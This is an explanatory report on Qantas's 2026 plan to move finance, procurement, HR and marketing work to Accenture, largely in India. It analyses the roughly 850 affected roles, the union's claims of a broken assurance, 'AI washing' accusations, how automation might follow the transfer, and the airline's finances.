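# Qantas's 2026 plan to move corporate services to Accenture in India

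## What did Qantas announce, and how did the plan come about?

On 10 November 2026 the Australian airline group Qantas announced a multi-year partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture will take over some of the airline's corporate services, the back-office work done at head office, starting with finance, procurement, human resources and marketing. Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work, and teams in Australia will do the rest. Qantas expects the deal to affect around 850 roles, about 3% of its Australian workforce of 28,000, and plans to have the first changes in place by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). Qantas also said automation and AI would transform these services further over time.

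Several outlets reported 850 job cuts, and The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026) called them "mass redundancies". In Australian law, a redundancy is the end of a job because the employer no longer needs any of its own employees to do it. Qantas spoke of roles "affected". Its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, told staff by email that the airline had not yet settled individual outcomes and would consult the people concerned. The 850 are therefore positions that will change or disappear, and nobody yet knows how many people will lose their jobs. The 3% is a share of the whole Australian workforce, including pilots and cabin crew, so the proportion among head-office staff must be a good deal higher.

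Qantas, Australia's largest airline, has its head office at Mascot in Sydney. It operates domestic and international flights, freight services and loyalty programs, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Qantas Airways Limited enforceable undertaking*. The group includes the budget carrier Jetstar. Accenture is a global consulting and technology company that also runs parts of its clients' operations, often from countries with lower costs. It already has a joint venture with the telecommunications company Telstra, according to Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026). The Australian Services Union (ASU) represents the affected Qantas employees and has been the deal's most persistent critic.

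### Outsourcing, offshoring and AI washing

News reports on the deal use "outsourcing" and "offshoring" almost interchangeably and often mention AI alongside them, but each refers to a different change to a job.

Suppose Qantas employs a clerk in Sydney who checks suppliers' invoices against purchase orders and approves them for payment. Qantas could outsource the job by paying another company to do it. If that company used its own clerk in Sydney, the work would change employer but stay in Australia. Qantas could also offshore the job, which means moving it abroad. It could do this without a contractor by opening an office in India and hiring a clerk there. National Australia Bank seems to be doing something similar. Newell's *Hundreds of Qantas jobs bound for India as outsourcing talks begin* reports that the bank said in May it would hire another 1,000 staff at offices in Vietnam and India.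 Or Qantas could automate the job, using software to read the invoices, match them to the orders and pass only the unusual ones to the clerk in Sydney. With enough automation, Qantas would need fewer clerks without moving the work to anyone else.

The November 2026 plan combines these changes. Most of the work moves from Qantas employees in Australia to Accenture employees in India, so Qantas outsources and offshores it at the same time. Software is then supposed to take over some of the Accenture employees' work. The work that Accenture keeps in Australia is at first only outsourced. In either case, the Sydney clerk's role with Qantas changes or ends before the automation arrives, however well the automation works.

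Critics have accused Qantas of "AI washing". Jose and Chen (2026), in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, define this as attributing layoffs to AI when the main driver may be broader cost-cutting, such as moving jobs offshore. For example, a company would be AI washing if it announced that AI had made a Sydney clerk unnecessary when a lower-paid clerk in India was now checking the same invoices by much the same method. A company that mentions AI when announcing offshoring is not necessarily AI washing, since it may have real plans to automate the work once it has moved.

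### How the plan came to light

Qantas and the ASU were arguing about AI and head-office jobs well before reports of a deal with Accenture. The airline announced redundancies at Mascot in December 2025 and ended 30 roles there in February 2026, saying it was simplifying its management structure. The ASU said it had heard that AI would replace those roles, which Qantas denied (Croft, 2026, *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI*). The airline also said that this restructure should bring no further cuts, but the union wanted to know whether the 30 roles were one round of several. Its New South Wales secretary, Angus McFarland, threatened to lodge a dispute with the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, according to Cyber Daily. Qantas's February statements covered the restructure then under way, and nothing published links it to the later Accenture deal.

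The subject came up again in May, when Hudson told a conference held by the investment bank Macquarie that the airline's AI plan would make it more efficient and was not merely about "headcount reduction". The ASU asked for an urgent meeting with her. It feared that AI would be "a high-tech smokescreen for further job slashing" and complained that Qantas had refused to write basic workforce protections and consultation requirements into recent agreements, Cyber Daily reported. If the union is right about that refusal, it entered August without the written safeguards it had wanted and had to rely more on what Qantas told it.

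At the start of August, the press reported that Qantas was working with Accenture on a plan, known internally as Project iQ, that could send up to 1,000 roles in marketing, finance, human resources and other back-office functions to India. According to Information Age, the Australian Financial Review described the discussions as "advanced". Accounts agreed on the substance of the plan but differed on which newspaper broke the story. *Qantas moves to quell offshoring speculation* (Nelson, 2026) credited The Australian on 4 August, but *‘No decisions have been made’ on offshoring, Qantas says* (Nelson, 2026), the version a sister publication ran six days later, credited the Financial Review, as did most other outlets.

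In August, Newell named Rachel Yangoyan, the airline's chief technology, AI and transformation officer, as the executive launching Project iQ, and wrote that the project was meant to cut costs and bring more AI into the airline. Newell also wrote that roles in finance, marketing and human resources had already come up as possible candidates for outsourcing, but did not name a source. IANS's *Qantas considers outsourcing up to 1,000 corporate roles to India* (2026) also described a programme of cost-cutting and AI-led change. Journalists thus presented both lower costs and AI as aims from the first reports onward, while Qantas spoke of modernisation and better outcomes for customers and staff in its own statement at the time.

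The later quarrel depends on that statement. In it, a Qantas spokesperson said that the airline, "like all organisations", had been looking for ways to speed up its use of technology and AI and exploring partnerships that could help. The spokesperson described the talks with Accenture as "early-stage discussions" and said that the two companies had no formal agreement and that Qantas had made no decisions. The spokesperson added that Qantas had recently created thousands of Australian jobs for engineers, pilots, cabin crew and other operational staff, that it would hire thousands more, and that a technology hub with more than 400 roles would open in Adelaide the following month. People Matters' *Qantas in talks with Accenture* shows that Qantas gave nearly the same wording to the Financial Review and 9News, which suggests that it had prepared the statement in advance.

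In its quoted comments, Qantas did not mention India or offshoring, and it neither confirmed nor rejected the figure of 1,000. Information Age reported that Qantas had "denied" that job losses were on the cards. The spokesperson may have said more than the article quotes, but the quoted claim that nobody had decided anything does not rule out job losses. The passage about new jobs does not rule them out either, because those jobs involve different work, and an accounts clerk is unlikely to be able to move into a job as a pilot or an aircraft engineer.

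### The assurance the union says it received

According to the ASU, Qantas went further in private. Scott Cowen, the union's assistant national secretary, said in August it was "not in dispute" that the airline was considering a proposal from Accenture, but stressed that "Qantas has informed that there is no plan to offshore any Australian jobs". He called this a commitment and warned that breaking it would be a "deep breach of trust" with the Australian public.

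On the day of the November announcement, Cowen said Qantas had "told us directly there was no plan to offshore any jobs" and that its staff now had a right to an explanation. Australian Aviation's *'Keep your word'* (2026) reported that the union demanded the airline "keep its commitment" and explain honestly what had changed since August.

Someone at Qantas probably said something close to what Cowen reports. The union made the claim publicly in August, when news of the talks was fresh and three months before it had a broken promise to complain about, and its wording has hardly changed since. Qantas also had an early chance to correct the claim. In February it had publicly contradicted the union's claim about AI and the 30 roles at Mascot, but there is no sign that it did the same in August.

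The union is still the only source for the assurance, though. None of the published accounts names the person who gave it or indicates whether it was in writing. They also differ on who received it. Cowen says Qantas told the union, whereas Australian Aviation refers to assurances to employees. The reported scope of the assurance varies too. In August, Information Age paraphrased Qantas as promising that it had no plans to "cut or offshore" jobs, but its quote from Cowen mentions only offshoring. If the assurance covered only offshoring, a redundancy that involved no move overseas would not have broken it.

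The November announcement does not contradict what Qantas said in public. Qantas could have been in early talks and undecided on 4 August, then agreed to a deal by 10 November. But the announcement casts some doubt on how early the talks were. It came only fourteen weeks later, and the partner, destination and main functions match what newspapers had reported in August, with about 850 roles instead of "up to 1,000". This suggests that the proposal was already largely worked out when Qantas described the discussions as early-stage, and the Financial Review's "advanced" now looks like the better description. Management may still not have made up its mind at that point.

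The private assurance is much harder to reconcile with what followed. If Qantas told the union in August that it had no plan to offshore any jobs, that was no longer true by November. Whether it was untrue in August depends on what "plan" meant. Qantas could argue that a proposal still under discussion is not a plan until management approves it, but most employees would not use the word so narrowly. A company in talks about sending its back-office work to India has at least the beginnings of a plan, and staff who were told otherwise have reason to feel misled, even if the statement was defensible.

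Cowen's reading also has a weakness, because it treats "There is no plan", a statement about the present, as a promise about the future. The union seems to have noticed the difference, because in August it also called on Qantas to rule out offshoring the 1,000 roles. Doing so would have been a commitment, and no report shows that Qantas made it. Without a note of the conversation or the airline's internal papers from that month, it is not possible to say whether Qantas misled the union or changed its mind.

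Qantas does not appear to have answered the charge. In a statement to Reuters for its 12 November report, a spokesperson said the airline would continue to consult unions and was focused on "redeployment opportunities" (moves into other roles in the group) and support for affected staff. Jose and Chen noted that Qantas did not respond to the concerns about AI washing, and their report includes no explanation of what had changed since August. Qantas may simply be cautious during a consultation, but its silence does little to ease the trust problem it already has with its workforce. Newell recalled in August that the airline had illegally sacked nearly 2,000 workers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

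The ASU called its Qantas members to a meeting on the day of the announcement and said its priority was to keep as many of the jobs as possible in Australia. National politicians responded within two days. Asked about the Qantas cuts, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that AI "represents an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue", but did not address the move to India. Greens senator Barbara Pocock accused big companies of using AI as an excuse to cut jobs. In a Greens statement that the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper ran on 23 November, CPA's *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026), she also attacked the Labor government for failing to protect workers from "AI-driven job cuts", though that phrase assumes that AI is causing the cuts, the explanation she had called an excuse.

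## Which work is moving, and what happens to the 850 roles?

The partnership starts with four head-office departments: finance, procurement, marketing and "people", the airline's name for human resources. Hudson told staff in her email that the first changes should be in place by mid-2027 and the rest would follow "over coming years", according to International Business Times' *Qantas to Cut 850 Corporate Jobs and Move Roles Offshore* (2026). International Business Times also reported that the plan excludes pilots, flight crew and airport workers, while The New Daily said only that flight attendant and pilot roles were "unlikely to be affected".

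### The four departments

Qantas has named the departments but not the tasks that will move. In large companies generally, some of each department's work is much easier to move than the rest.

| Department | Usually easier to move | Usually harder to move |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Paying suppliers' invoices, checking expense claims, reconciling bank accounts | Preparing published accounts, tax, advising managers on big investments |
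| Procurement | Raising purchase orders, updating supplier records, chasing late deliveries | Negotiating major contracts, handling a supplier in trouble |
| Human resources | Updating staff records, answering questions about pay and leave, arranging interviews | Bargaining with unions, handling grievances, advising on dismissals |
| Marketing | Building emails from templates, resizing advertisements, compiling campaign reports | Brand strategy, sponsorship, devising campaigns |

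Tasks are easier to move when they are digital, follow written rules, recur in large numbers and can be checked from anywhere. Work that depends on judgement, Australian law or dealing with people face to face is harder to move. For example, *Senior Group Financial Accountant*, a Qantas job advertisement, offers a 12-month contract at the airline's corporate campus, in a team that produces the external financial reports, consolidates the accounts and advises on accounting standards. India has plenty of accountants who could do this work, but handing it over would take more time and supervision than handing over invoice processing.

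Most office jobs mix both kinds of task, so moving the easier ones rarely removes some jobs whole and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose ten procurement officers each spend 70% of their time raising orders and 30% negotiating with suppliers. If order-raising goes to India, the negotiating left in Sydney is enough work for three full-time officers. Qantas might then end seven roles and rewrite the other three, so the deal would affect all ten.

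Other large Australian companies have chosen similar work to offshore. When the supermarket chain Woolworths confirmed in June that it would move some corporate jobs overseas, media outlets expected hundreds to go, probably from information technology, finance and human resources, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia risks losing its corporate brain to offshoring* (2026). Its rival Coles also has a deal with Accenture, covering finance, human resources, marketing and technology, according to AAP's *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal*. The main difference at Qantas is that technology is not among the first departments to move.

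### What later waves could include

It is unclear whether the later changes will reach other departments or only complete the move in the first four. Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026), which drew on an internal memo, named only those four as targets for reductions. But the August reports about Project iQ also mentioned "other back-office functions", which could include legal work or information technology.

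Qantas says the partnership will modernise its back-end systems and data, which could change the work of the technology staff who look after them. But the airline has been building up an in-house technology team in Adelaide, so it evidently does not want to hand all such work to a contractor. It has not said which technology work will stay in-house.

Qantas has not said whether Jetstar employees are among the 850. The announcement came from the Qantas Group, which owns Jetstar, and the 3% figure is a share of the whole group's Australian workforce. But Australian Aviation reported that the 850 jobs would go from the Mascot headquarters, and Jetstar's head office is in Melbourne, so the early changes will probably affect mainly Qantas's own head office. Jetstar could still be included later, especially if the two airlines share finance or purchasing systems.

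The 850 figure seems to cover all the waves. Information Age wrote that the cuts would come "over the coming years", starting with the four departments. If so, fewer than 850 roles will change by mid-2027, perhaps far fewer. Qantas has not described 850 as a ceiling, so the total could rise if the plan later extends to other departments.

### What can happen to a role

Most of the work will go to Accenture's teams in India and some to its teams in Australia. Qantas employees whose work stays in Australia may still not be able to move to Accenture with it. When Telstra set up its data and AI joint venture with Accenture, it offered its core data and AI staff places in the venture, according to iTnews' *Telstra-Accenture Data and AI joint venture to cut 209 positions*. No published account of the Qantas deal mentions a similar offer.

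Other roles may end without anybody taking over the work. According to the memo seen by Australian Aviation, Qantas wants to "simplify" parts of its corporate function and "reduce duplication". For example, if two teams each keep a list of approved suppliers, merging the lists removes the work of maintaining one of them. Qantas could in principle have made this kind of change without Accenture or workers in India, and with little or no AI.

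According to Qantas, automation would come after the handover, so it would mostly replace Accenture employees or reduce the number Accenture needs to hire. Some automation could happen before then, or during the handover, but Qantas has given no examples.

Redeployment means giving an employee whose work has moved another job at Qantas. If a payroll officer's tasks moved to India and the officer took another job at the airline, the role would still count among the 850, although nobody had been dismissed. Hudson promised redeployment "where possible", along with retraining, but has given no target for how many people it should cover.

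International Business Times reported that neither company has said how many of the 850 roles will be automated rather than relocated. Qantas has also not disclosed the contract's value or the savings it expects. Published reports don't break the roles down by department or give the number of Accenture employees who will do the work.

The number of people Accenture assigns to the work would be especially useful to outsiders trying to test the airline's description of the plan. If Accenture put 800 people on work that 850 Qantas employees used to do, the deal would be almost entirely a relocation. If it needed only 300, simpler processes, automation or Accenture's economies of scale would have to account for much of the difference. The comparison would be rough, since a contractor can share staff among several clients and some Qantas employees would keep part of their old work.

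### "Cut", "outsourced" or "affected"

News outlets used the figure of 850 for at least three different claims.

Qantas said about 850 roles would be affected. This is the weakest claim about the roles because it would be true even if some employees kept their jobs with new duties. Xinhua used similar wording, reporting that the jobs were "expected to be affected".

A report that Qantas will cut 850 jobs makes the stronger claim that the airline will end up with 850 fewer positions of this kind. The New Daily wrote of the "sudden axing of 850 jobs", and International Business Times and Information Age also wrote that Qantas would cut them. Even this would not mean 850 dismissals, because some employees could move to other posts or leave by choice.

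Australian Aviation reported in its headline that Qantas "outsources" 850 jobs, which implies that another company will take over the work of all 850. That would be wrong for any role that disappears because Qantas merges two processes or stops doing something altogether. The Queenslander's *Qantas to slash hundreds of jobs, send roles overseas* (2026) reported that the airline would "cut nearly 1000 jobs and outsource some roles". This rounds 850 up to nearly 1000 and makes outsourcing sound like an addition to the cuts, when it is the main way Qantas plans to make them.

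In the procurement example above, ten roles were affected and seven cut. Accenture might use five or eight people for the transferred work. Any of these numbers would be accurate in a headline that made clear what the number measured.

Qantas's wording is the most accurate of the three while consultation continues, but it is also the gentlest and probably understates what is coming. The airline is handing over work its own employees do now, and Hudson told staff that one purpose was "becoming more efficient". Australian Aviation, after seeing the memo, reported that Qantas intended to "remove" 850 local jobs. Hudson would hardly have needed to stress redeployment and retraining if most of the affected employees were keeping their jobs with a few new duties. Most of the 850 positions will probably go.

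Some reporting has also misstated how much work is moving. Qantas said that *some* corporate services would go to Accenture and that most of the work in those services would be done in India. Information Age reported that "most Qantas back-office functions" would be delivered from India, which is a much larger share than the announcement supports.

### The timetable and the seven-year term

Qantas has a little over seven months between the announcement and the middle of 2027 to consult employees and unions, settle what happens to each person in the first wave, and get Accenture ready to take over. Such a handover normally means writing down how each task works, training the new team and having both teams do the work side by side for a while. The people whose roles are ending know the tasks best, so Qantas will probably need some of them to help train their replacements. That gives the airline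 a practical reason to treat them well until the transfer is finished, and perhaps to pay some of them to stay until then.

The length of the contract is less certain. International Business Times reported that the partnership would run for seven years and attributed the figure to Qantas. Other reports of the announcement call it a "multi-year" deal or give no length. Seven years would be normal for a large outsourcing contract, but the figure needs a second source.

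If it is right, the partnership would last until about late 2033, leaving more than six years after the first wave for further transfers and for automation. A partnership that long would also make the move hard to reverse, because by the early 2030s Qantas would have few employees left who had done the work, and bringing it back would mean hiring and training a new team.

### New jobs in Adelaide and elsewhere

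In a statement that day, Hudson said redeployment could include "new roles we're creating in Australia". The clearest example is the Qantas Product Innovation Centre in Adelaide. The airline projected that the centre would have "more than 420 highly-skilled technology roles over the next three years" and bring "critical innovation capability in-house", according to iTnews' *Qantas builds digital and AI centre in Adelaide*. Qantas planned to open it in March 2026, but in August said the opening was still a month away.

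The centre is an investment in Australian jobs, but it offers little to most of the 850 affected employees. Even if Qantas reserved all 420 posts for them, fewer than half would get one. Qantas will not do that, because the centre needs particular skills and Qantas planned it about a year before announcing the Accenture deal. Some posts may already have gone to other people. The 420 jobs would have existed without the outsourcing, so subtracting them from the 850 does not give the deal's net effect on employment.

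The kind of work is a bigger obstacle than the number of posts. Qantas said the centre would employ product managers, digital experience designers, software engineers, and data and AI specialists. A marketing employee who already runs the airline's website or app campaigns might make a good product manager, because product managers decide what customers need and in what order to build it. A finance analyst who writes database queries every day could retrain as a data specialist. An accounts clerk or a recruitment coordinator would be starting almost from scratch, and few of them would become software engineers after a few months of retraining.

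They would also face competition for the junior posts. Qantas has an agreement with Adelaide University to recruit graduates directly into the centre, iTnews reported. Those graduates will have recent technical training, and many will already live in Adelaide. A Sydney employee would have to move more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with a family, unless Qantas allowed remote work. The airline has not said whether it would do so or whether it would pay for relocation.

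Some employees may find operational work more realistic. The thousands of jobs Qantas said in August it would create include cabin crew roles, which require far less training than flying or repairing aircraft. Someone from human resources could make the change, but would have to work shifts, spend nights away from home and quite possibly accept lower pay. For a mid-career specialist, it would be more like starting again than being redeployed.

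The closest match would be another head-office job, but the deal is reducing the number of those jobs. Companies that outsource their back office usually keep a small team to manage the contractor, check its work and make the decisions they cannot delegate. Experienced finance and procurement staff would suit those roles, but Qantas has not said how many there will be. The ASU wants every affected worker to have "a real choice about their future at the airline". For many of those in Sydney, that will depend more on the size of this team than on the centre in Adelaide.

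## What reason did Qantas give, and where does AI enter the plan?

Hudson gave the airline's reasons in the public release and in her email to staff on 10 November. One was the state of its software. International Business Times reported that she wrote that Qantas, like every airline, runs on technology it has built up over decades, including "more than 1,000 legacy applications" that were not designed to work together.

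A legacy application is old software that a company still depends on and finds hard to connect or replace. An airline might have one for crew rosters, another for spare parts and several for its accounts, each from a different decade and supplier. According to IANS's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026), Hudson said these systems had "become increasingly complex to maintain" and that Qantas spends more than A$1 billion a year on technology. That sum also covers new projects such as the Adelaide centre. Qantas has not said how much of it maintains old applications, or how many of the 1,000 applications belong to the four departments that move first, so neither figure measures how bad the problem is in the back office.

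Hudson's other main argument was that Qantas had to keep up with leading companies elsewhere, which had already gone a long way towards remaking their work with AI and other technology. "The scale and speed of change in this space is unprecedented," she wrote. The New Daily reported that she called modernising a "critical next step".

Her other stated aim was greater efficiency, so that the airline could keep investing in customers and staff. Hudson did not say how much of that efficiency she expected to come from better software, from removing duplicate steps or from paying less per hour of work.

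Her complaint about old, disconnected systems is believable, and Qantas has long had this problem. *Qantas restructures IT team*, an iTnews article probably from the early 2010s (it names a supplier that disappeared in a 2013 merger), reported that the airline relied on outside companies for 80% of its IT. Amadeus supplied the passenger management software, IBM the infrastructure and Fujitsu the staff's computing, while TCS and Mahindra Satyam managed applications. Some Qantas staff were "duplicating what suppliers were contracted to do". Using contractors did not prevent duplication then, and may have encouraged it. Accenture will reduce it only if someone retires the overlapping systems.

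The argument about pace is a reason to act, but it does not favour this deal over the alternatives. Qantas could have kept its finance staff and hired Accenture only to rebuild the systems. Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026) quotes Hudson as saying of data and AI skills that "we cannot hire at the pace this work needs", but does not give its source. If she said it, it explains why Qantas wanted a technology partner, but not why that partner should also process invoices, or do so in India.

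### What Qantas claimed about AI

Qantas said that AI will do some of the work of the 850 roles later, and that it must reorganise now because of AI. It did not say that AI already does that work, though reports of the deal tend to conflate the three claims.

AI does not already do the corporate work, or Qantas would not need Accenture's teams in India to take it over. The airline's published examples of AI in use come from flight operations rather than office work. HR Leader reported that in May Hudson described a tool that three people had built in four weeks. It combines schedules, maintenance records, rosters, weather and information about connecting passengers to predict each day's punctuality, and Hudson credited it with improving on-time performance by three to four points. Australian Aviation's *Qantas to embrace AI in 2026, says Hudson* described a trial with Brisbane Airport in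 which cameras and AI record the 50 or so tasks needed to get an aircraft ready for its next flight. In the same article, Hudson mentioned "HR functions" only as one of the areas where she saw opportunities. Qantas has published no figure for how much of its finance or human resources work AI does today.

In the release, as Novaknown quotes it, Qantas said that the services moving to Accenture would "in time be transformed further with automation and AI". It did not say when this would happen or how much of the work it would affect. "Transformed" is weaker than "replaced", since AI that helped an Accenture employee finish twice as many invoices would transform the work without removing the employee. Makhana Mornings' *Qantas–Accenture partnership puts India at centre of corporate service delivery* (2026) pointed out that any productivity gains are still intentions.

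Qantas's interest in AI predates the deal. In December 2025, when Qantas announced its restructure, Hudson said it was looking for a chief AI officer to lead "implementation and scaling", according to Australian Aviation (2026). Yangoyan, who later launched Project iQ, took up her newly created post in charge of technology and AI at about the same time, as The Nightly's *Qantas job losses confirmed as airline reshuffles leadership team* reported. A new executive title is little evidence of results, but it makes it unlikely that Qantas thought of AI only when it needed to explain the cuts.

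Hudson argued most strongly that AI forces Qantas to reorganise now, because other companies are changing and Qantas would otherwise fall behind. In the passages that news outlets quoted, she named none of those companies and gave no example of an airline that had suffered by waiting. Her claim is plausible but hard to check. It could also be true even if AI does none of the 850 jobs yet, because a company can reorganise to prepare for technology it has not installed.

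Some coverage blurred this distinction. The New Daily wrote that Hudson "blamed" the pace of AI for the sudden axing of the jobs, but in the lines it quoted she did not say that AI had made anyone's work unnecessary. Information Age reported that AI and automation would play a "central role" in redesigning how the work gets done, and also that they would come "eventually". Both can be true if AI is central to Qantas's eventual goal but not part of its first steps. The critics Jose and Chen reported on see that order as a reason to doubt that AI explains the cuts at all.

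Qantas has been fairly consistent about its reasons: it also cited technology and AI when news of the talks broke in August. What it told the union that month is more disputed than the first accounts suggested. Novaknown reports that Qantas has now responded to the ASU's charge by saying it had "never given assurances to the union" that some jobs would stay onshore. Novaknown also quotes a narrower version from Cowen, that Qantas had said it had no plan to offshore 1,000 jobs, which a deal affecting 850 roles would not strictly contradict.

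### From transfer to automation, one invoice at a time

Qantas has said that Accenture will take over the services and that automation and AI will follow, but the steps in between are less clear. Hudson told staff that the two companies would redesign and simplify corporate functions together, and Qantas says it will modernise its systems, processes and data. At least some of this has to happen before much automation can, because a process is hard to automate when every team carries it out differently. Novaknown reports that the Australian Financial Review's Chanticleer column described a similar pattern, in which companies offshore jobs and later automate them, as "becoming a common sight in corporate Australia".

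To see what would change and when, suppose a laundry cleans 5,000 cabin blankets for Qantas at A$2 each and bills A$11,000, including 10% tax. But the airport stores team has counted only 4,800 blankets back.

A clerk in Sydney types the invoice into the accounts system, finds the purchase order and delivery record, and checks that all three agree, which accountants call three-way matching. They don't agree, so the clerk emails the laundry and the airport, learns that 200 blankets are missing and gets a corrected bill for A$10,560. A manager approves it and the clerk schedules the payment.

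When the work transfers, an Accenture employee in India gets access to the same systems and learns to do what the Sydney clerk did. The invoice still goes through the same steps, and the transfer doesn't require AI.

Standardisation changes the records and the rules. Procurement might list the laundry under its legal name and the accounts team under its trading name, while the airport uses only a delivery code. An experienced clerk would recognise all three as the same company, but matching software can link them only if someone has given the records a common supplier number. Qantas and Accenture would also need to agree on one form of purchase order, one rule for who may approve what amount, and one limit below which a mismatch can go through.

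After that, ordinary software can pay every invoice that agrees with its order and delivery record. Companies have automated this matching for decades, and it doesn't need AI in the current sense. For awkward cases, AI can read an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, trace the missing blankets through several records and draft the email to the laundry. An employee would still check the largest payments and the disputes the software could not settle.

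Difficult cases take up a disproportionate share of the time. If a team spends 100 hours on 1,000 invoices, and 200 difficult ones take half of that time, software that pays the other 800 handles 80% of the invoices but saves only 50 hours. AI is valuable to a plan like this mainly because it could reduce the 50 hours spent on the difficult invoices.

Old software complicates every step. Some applications don't let other programs request records, so a person has to find each record on a screen and retype it. Others update only overnight, so the delivery record may be missing when the invoice arrives. Current AI agents can partly work around these problems by operating the screens as a person would. But if the laundry appears twice in the supplier list, an agent may pay it twice, and an error in the agent's instructions can affect thousands of invoices before anyone notices.

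Linking the applications directly to one another becomes unmanageable as their number grows. With *n* applications there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 applications make 499,500 pairs. Most pairs never need to exchange anything, but linking even 1% of them would take about 5,000 connections. The usual solution is a data platform, a central store to which each application sends its records in a common format. This takes one connection per application, or 1,000 in all.

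The punctuality tool complicates Hudson's argument a little. Three people combined several kinds of data for it in only four weeks, so the old systems evidently do not block every use of AI. But forecasting is easier than processing invoices, because a forecast only has to read data and can still be useful when a few records are missing. Invoice software has to change the accounts and send money, so the records need to be right.

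Qantas could have standardised and automated the work in Sydney first, then decided how many roles it still needed. Transferring the work first has some practical advantages. The contractor has to document each task to take it over, and any wage savings, which Qantas has not explicitly given as a motive, start before the software is ready. But the people who know why the records disagree may have left by the time anyone tries to fix them.

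### What Accenture brings

In August, Information Age's *Qantas denies 1,000 job outsourcing reports* described the proposed partnership as a way for the airline to use Accenture's AI expertise to reform its head office and hire customer-facing staff instead. Under the plan, Accenture therefore supplies people to run the services and is also supposed to help rebuild the systems and processes so that the services need fewer people.

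Qantas is paying partly for Accenture's experience. According to Novaknown, Hudson said that Accenture had done the same work for "other airlines". Novaknown took this as a sign that the deal is a standard outsourcing product and not a new technology. That is probably right, but a standard product is useful here because a contractor that has already set up invoice processing for another airline can bring a tested process, which makes standardisation faster.

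Accenture will also invest an undisclosed amount upfront in Qantas's data platforms, Makhana Mornings reported. If the money pays for the kind of central store described above, it addresses the obstacle Hudson complained about and is the clearest sign that the deal includes more than a change of workforce. Suppliers in long outsourcing contracts usually recover such investments through their fees, and a client that leaves early may have to repay what is outstanding. If Qantas owns the platform when the contract ends, it could move to another supplier or bring the work back with its data in good order, but leaving would be much harder if Accenture owns it.

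### Who would gain from automation

When a contractor runs a process, any saving from automating it goes first to the contractor. The client's share depends on the contract's pricing method, and it varies widely among the methods companies use.

Suppose a contractor handles 100,000 invoices a year with ten people. It charges the client A$300,000, spends A$250,000 and keeps A$50,000 as profit. Automation then lets five people do the work and cuts the contractor's costs to A$150,000, including the software. These figures are invented and are not estimates for Qantas.

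| How the client pays | Client's yearly bill after automation | Contractor's yearly profit after automation |
|---|---|---|
| A$30,000 for each worker | A$150,000 | Nothing |
| A$3 for each invoice | A$300,000 | A$150,000 |
| A$300,000, less half of any saving | A$250,000 | A$100,000 |
| A price that falls 5% a year, after three years | About A$257,000 | About A$107,000 |

If the client pays for each worker, it keeps all the savings from automation, but the contractor loses profit by automating and so has a strong reason to delay. If the client pays for each invoice processed, the contractor is eager to automate, but the client saves nothing until it negotiates a lower price. Sharing the savings gives both companies a reason to automate, though they may disagree about how to measure them.

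A falling price puts the most pressure on the contractor. In this example, a contractor that had automated nothing after three years would still spend A$250,000 to earn about A$257,000, a profit of about A$7,000. The client pays the lower price whether or not the technology works. Large contracts often combine several of these methods, with one price for routine transactions and another for projects.

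The terms of the Qantas contract are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of these incentives Accenture has. The incentives could affect when AI is introduced as much as the technology does. Moving work to lower-paid staff reduces the savings from automating each hour of it, so a process that was worth automating in Sydney may be less urgent to automate in India. Falling prices would counteract this, as would deadlines for automating particular processes, but Qantas has published no such deadlines.

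## What could Qantas save by moving the work to India?

Qantas has given no savings figure or contract value, and apparently no analyst has estimated either, so nobody outside Qantas and Accenture can check the financial case for the move, as Novaknown pointed out. But Qantas's accounts show the most the roles could cost it, and rough wage figures allow an estimate of how much it might save.

### The airline's finances

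Qantas (2026) reported that its revenue rose 7.1% to A$25.5 billion in the year to June 2026. Its underlying profit before tax, which leaves out one-off items such as legal settlements, fell 13.8% to A$2.06 billion. Net profit fell 19.7% to A$1.29 billion.

Higher fuel costs more than account for the fall in underlying profit. The conflict in the Middle East pushed up jet fuel prices from March to June, the last four months of the financial year. Qantas (2026) reports in its results presentation that higher prices would have cost it about A$1,010 million, but hedges (contracts that limit in advance what the airline pays) reduced this to A$610 million. Higher fares, extra passengers avoiding the Middle East and lower activity costs recovered A$190 million, leaving a net cost of A$420 million. Underlying profit fell by A$330 million, so it would have risen slightly without the conflict.

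The hedges helped less than they might have because they mainly covered crude oil. According to its results announcement (Qantas, 2026), the airline was largely exposed to a rise in the margin that refiners add for turning crude into jet fuel, which went from US$20 a barrel in February to a peak of about US$120.

In August the board dropped a A$150 million share buyback it had announced in February, saying fuel costs had used up the spare money. On 6 November, four days before the Accenture announcement, Qantas raised its fuel forecast for the half-year to December from A$3.6 billion to A$3.75 billion. It also doubled a planned cut in domestic flying for early 2027, from 2% to 4%, according to Xinhua's *Australian airline Qantas to adjust fares, capacity amid elevated fuel costs* (2026). The Queenslander put the increase in the fuel bill at A$200 million, apparently because it used rounded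 figures.

### Do these pressures explain the timing?

A large new fuel bill gives Qantas good reason to look for savings elsewhere. The airline also plans to spend between A$4.3 billion and A$4.6 billion in 2026-27, largely on aircraft, and expects its debt to end that year near the top of its target range. When Qantas published its results in August, Hudson said that costs would keep rising and that "increased use of technology and AI" would help the airline manage them.

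However, Qantas was hardly in financial trouble. Its underlying profit was almost the same as two years earlier, and it paid shareholders A$700 million in dividends during the year. The deal is also a poor way to offset a sudden rise in fuel prices, because the first roles will not move until about mid-2027 and Qantas will have to pay for redundancies and the handover before it saves much. By then, fuel could be much cheaper or even more expensive.

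The November fuel forecast cannot have caused the plan, which was already well advanced when talks with Accenture were reported in August. The fuel shock that began in March could have prompted it, since Qantas would have had several months to look for savings. But the airline had started restructuring its head office in December 2025, before fuel prices jumped.

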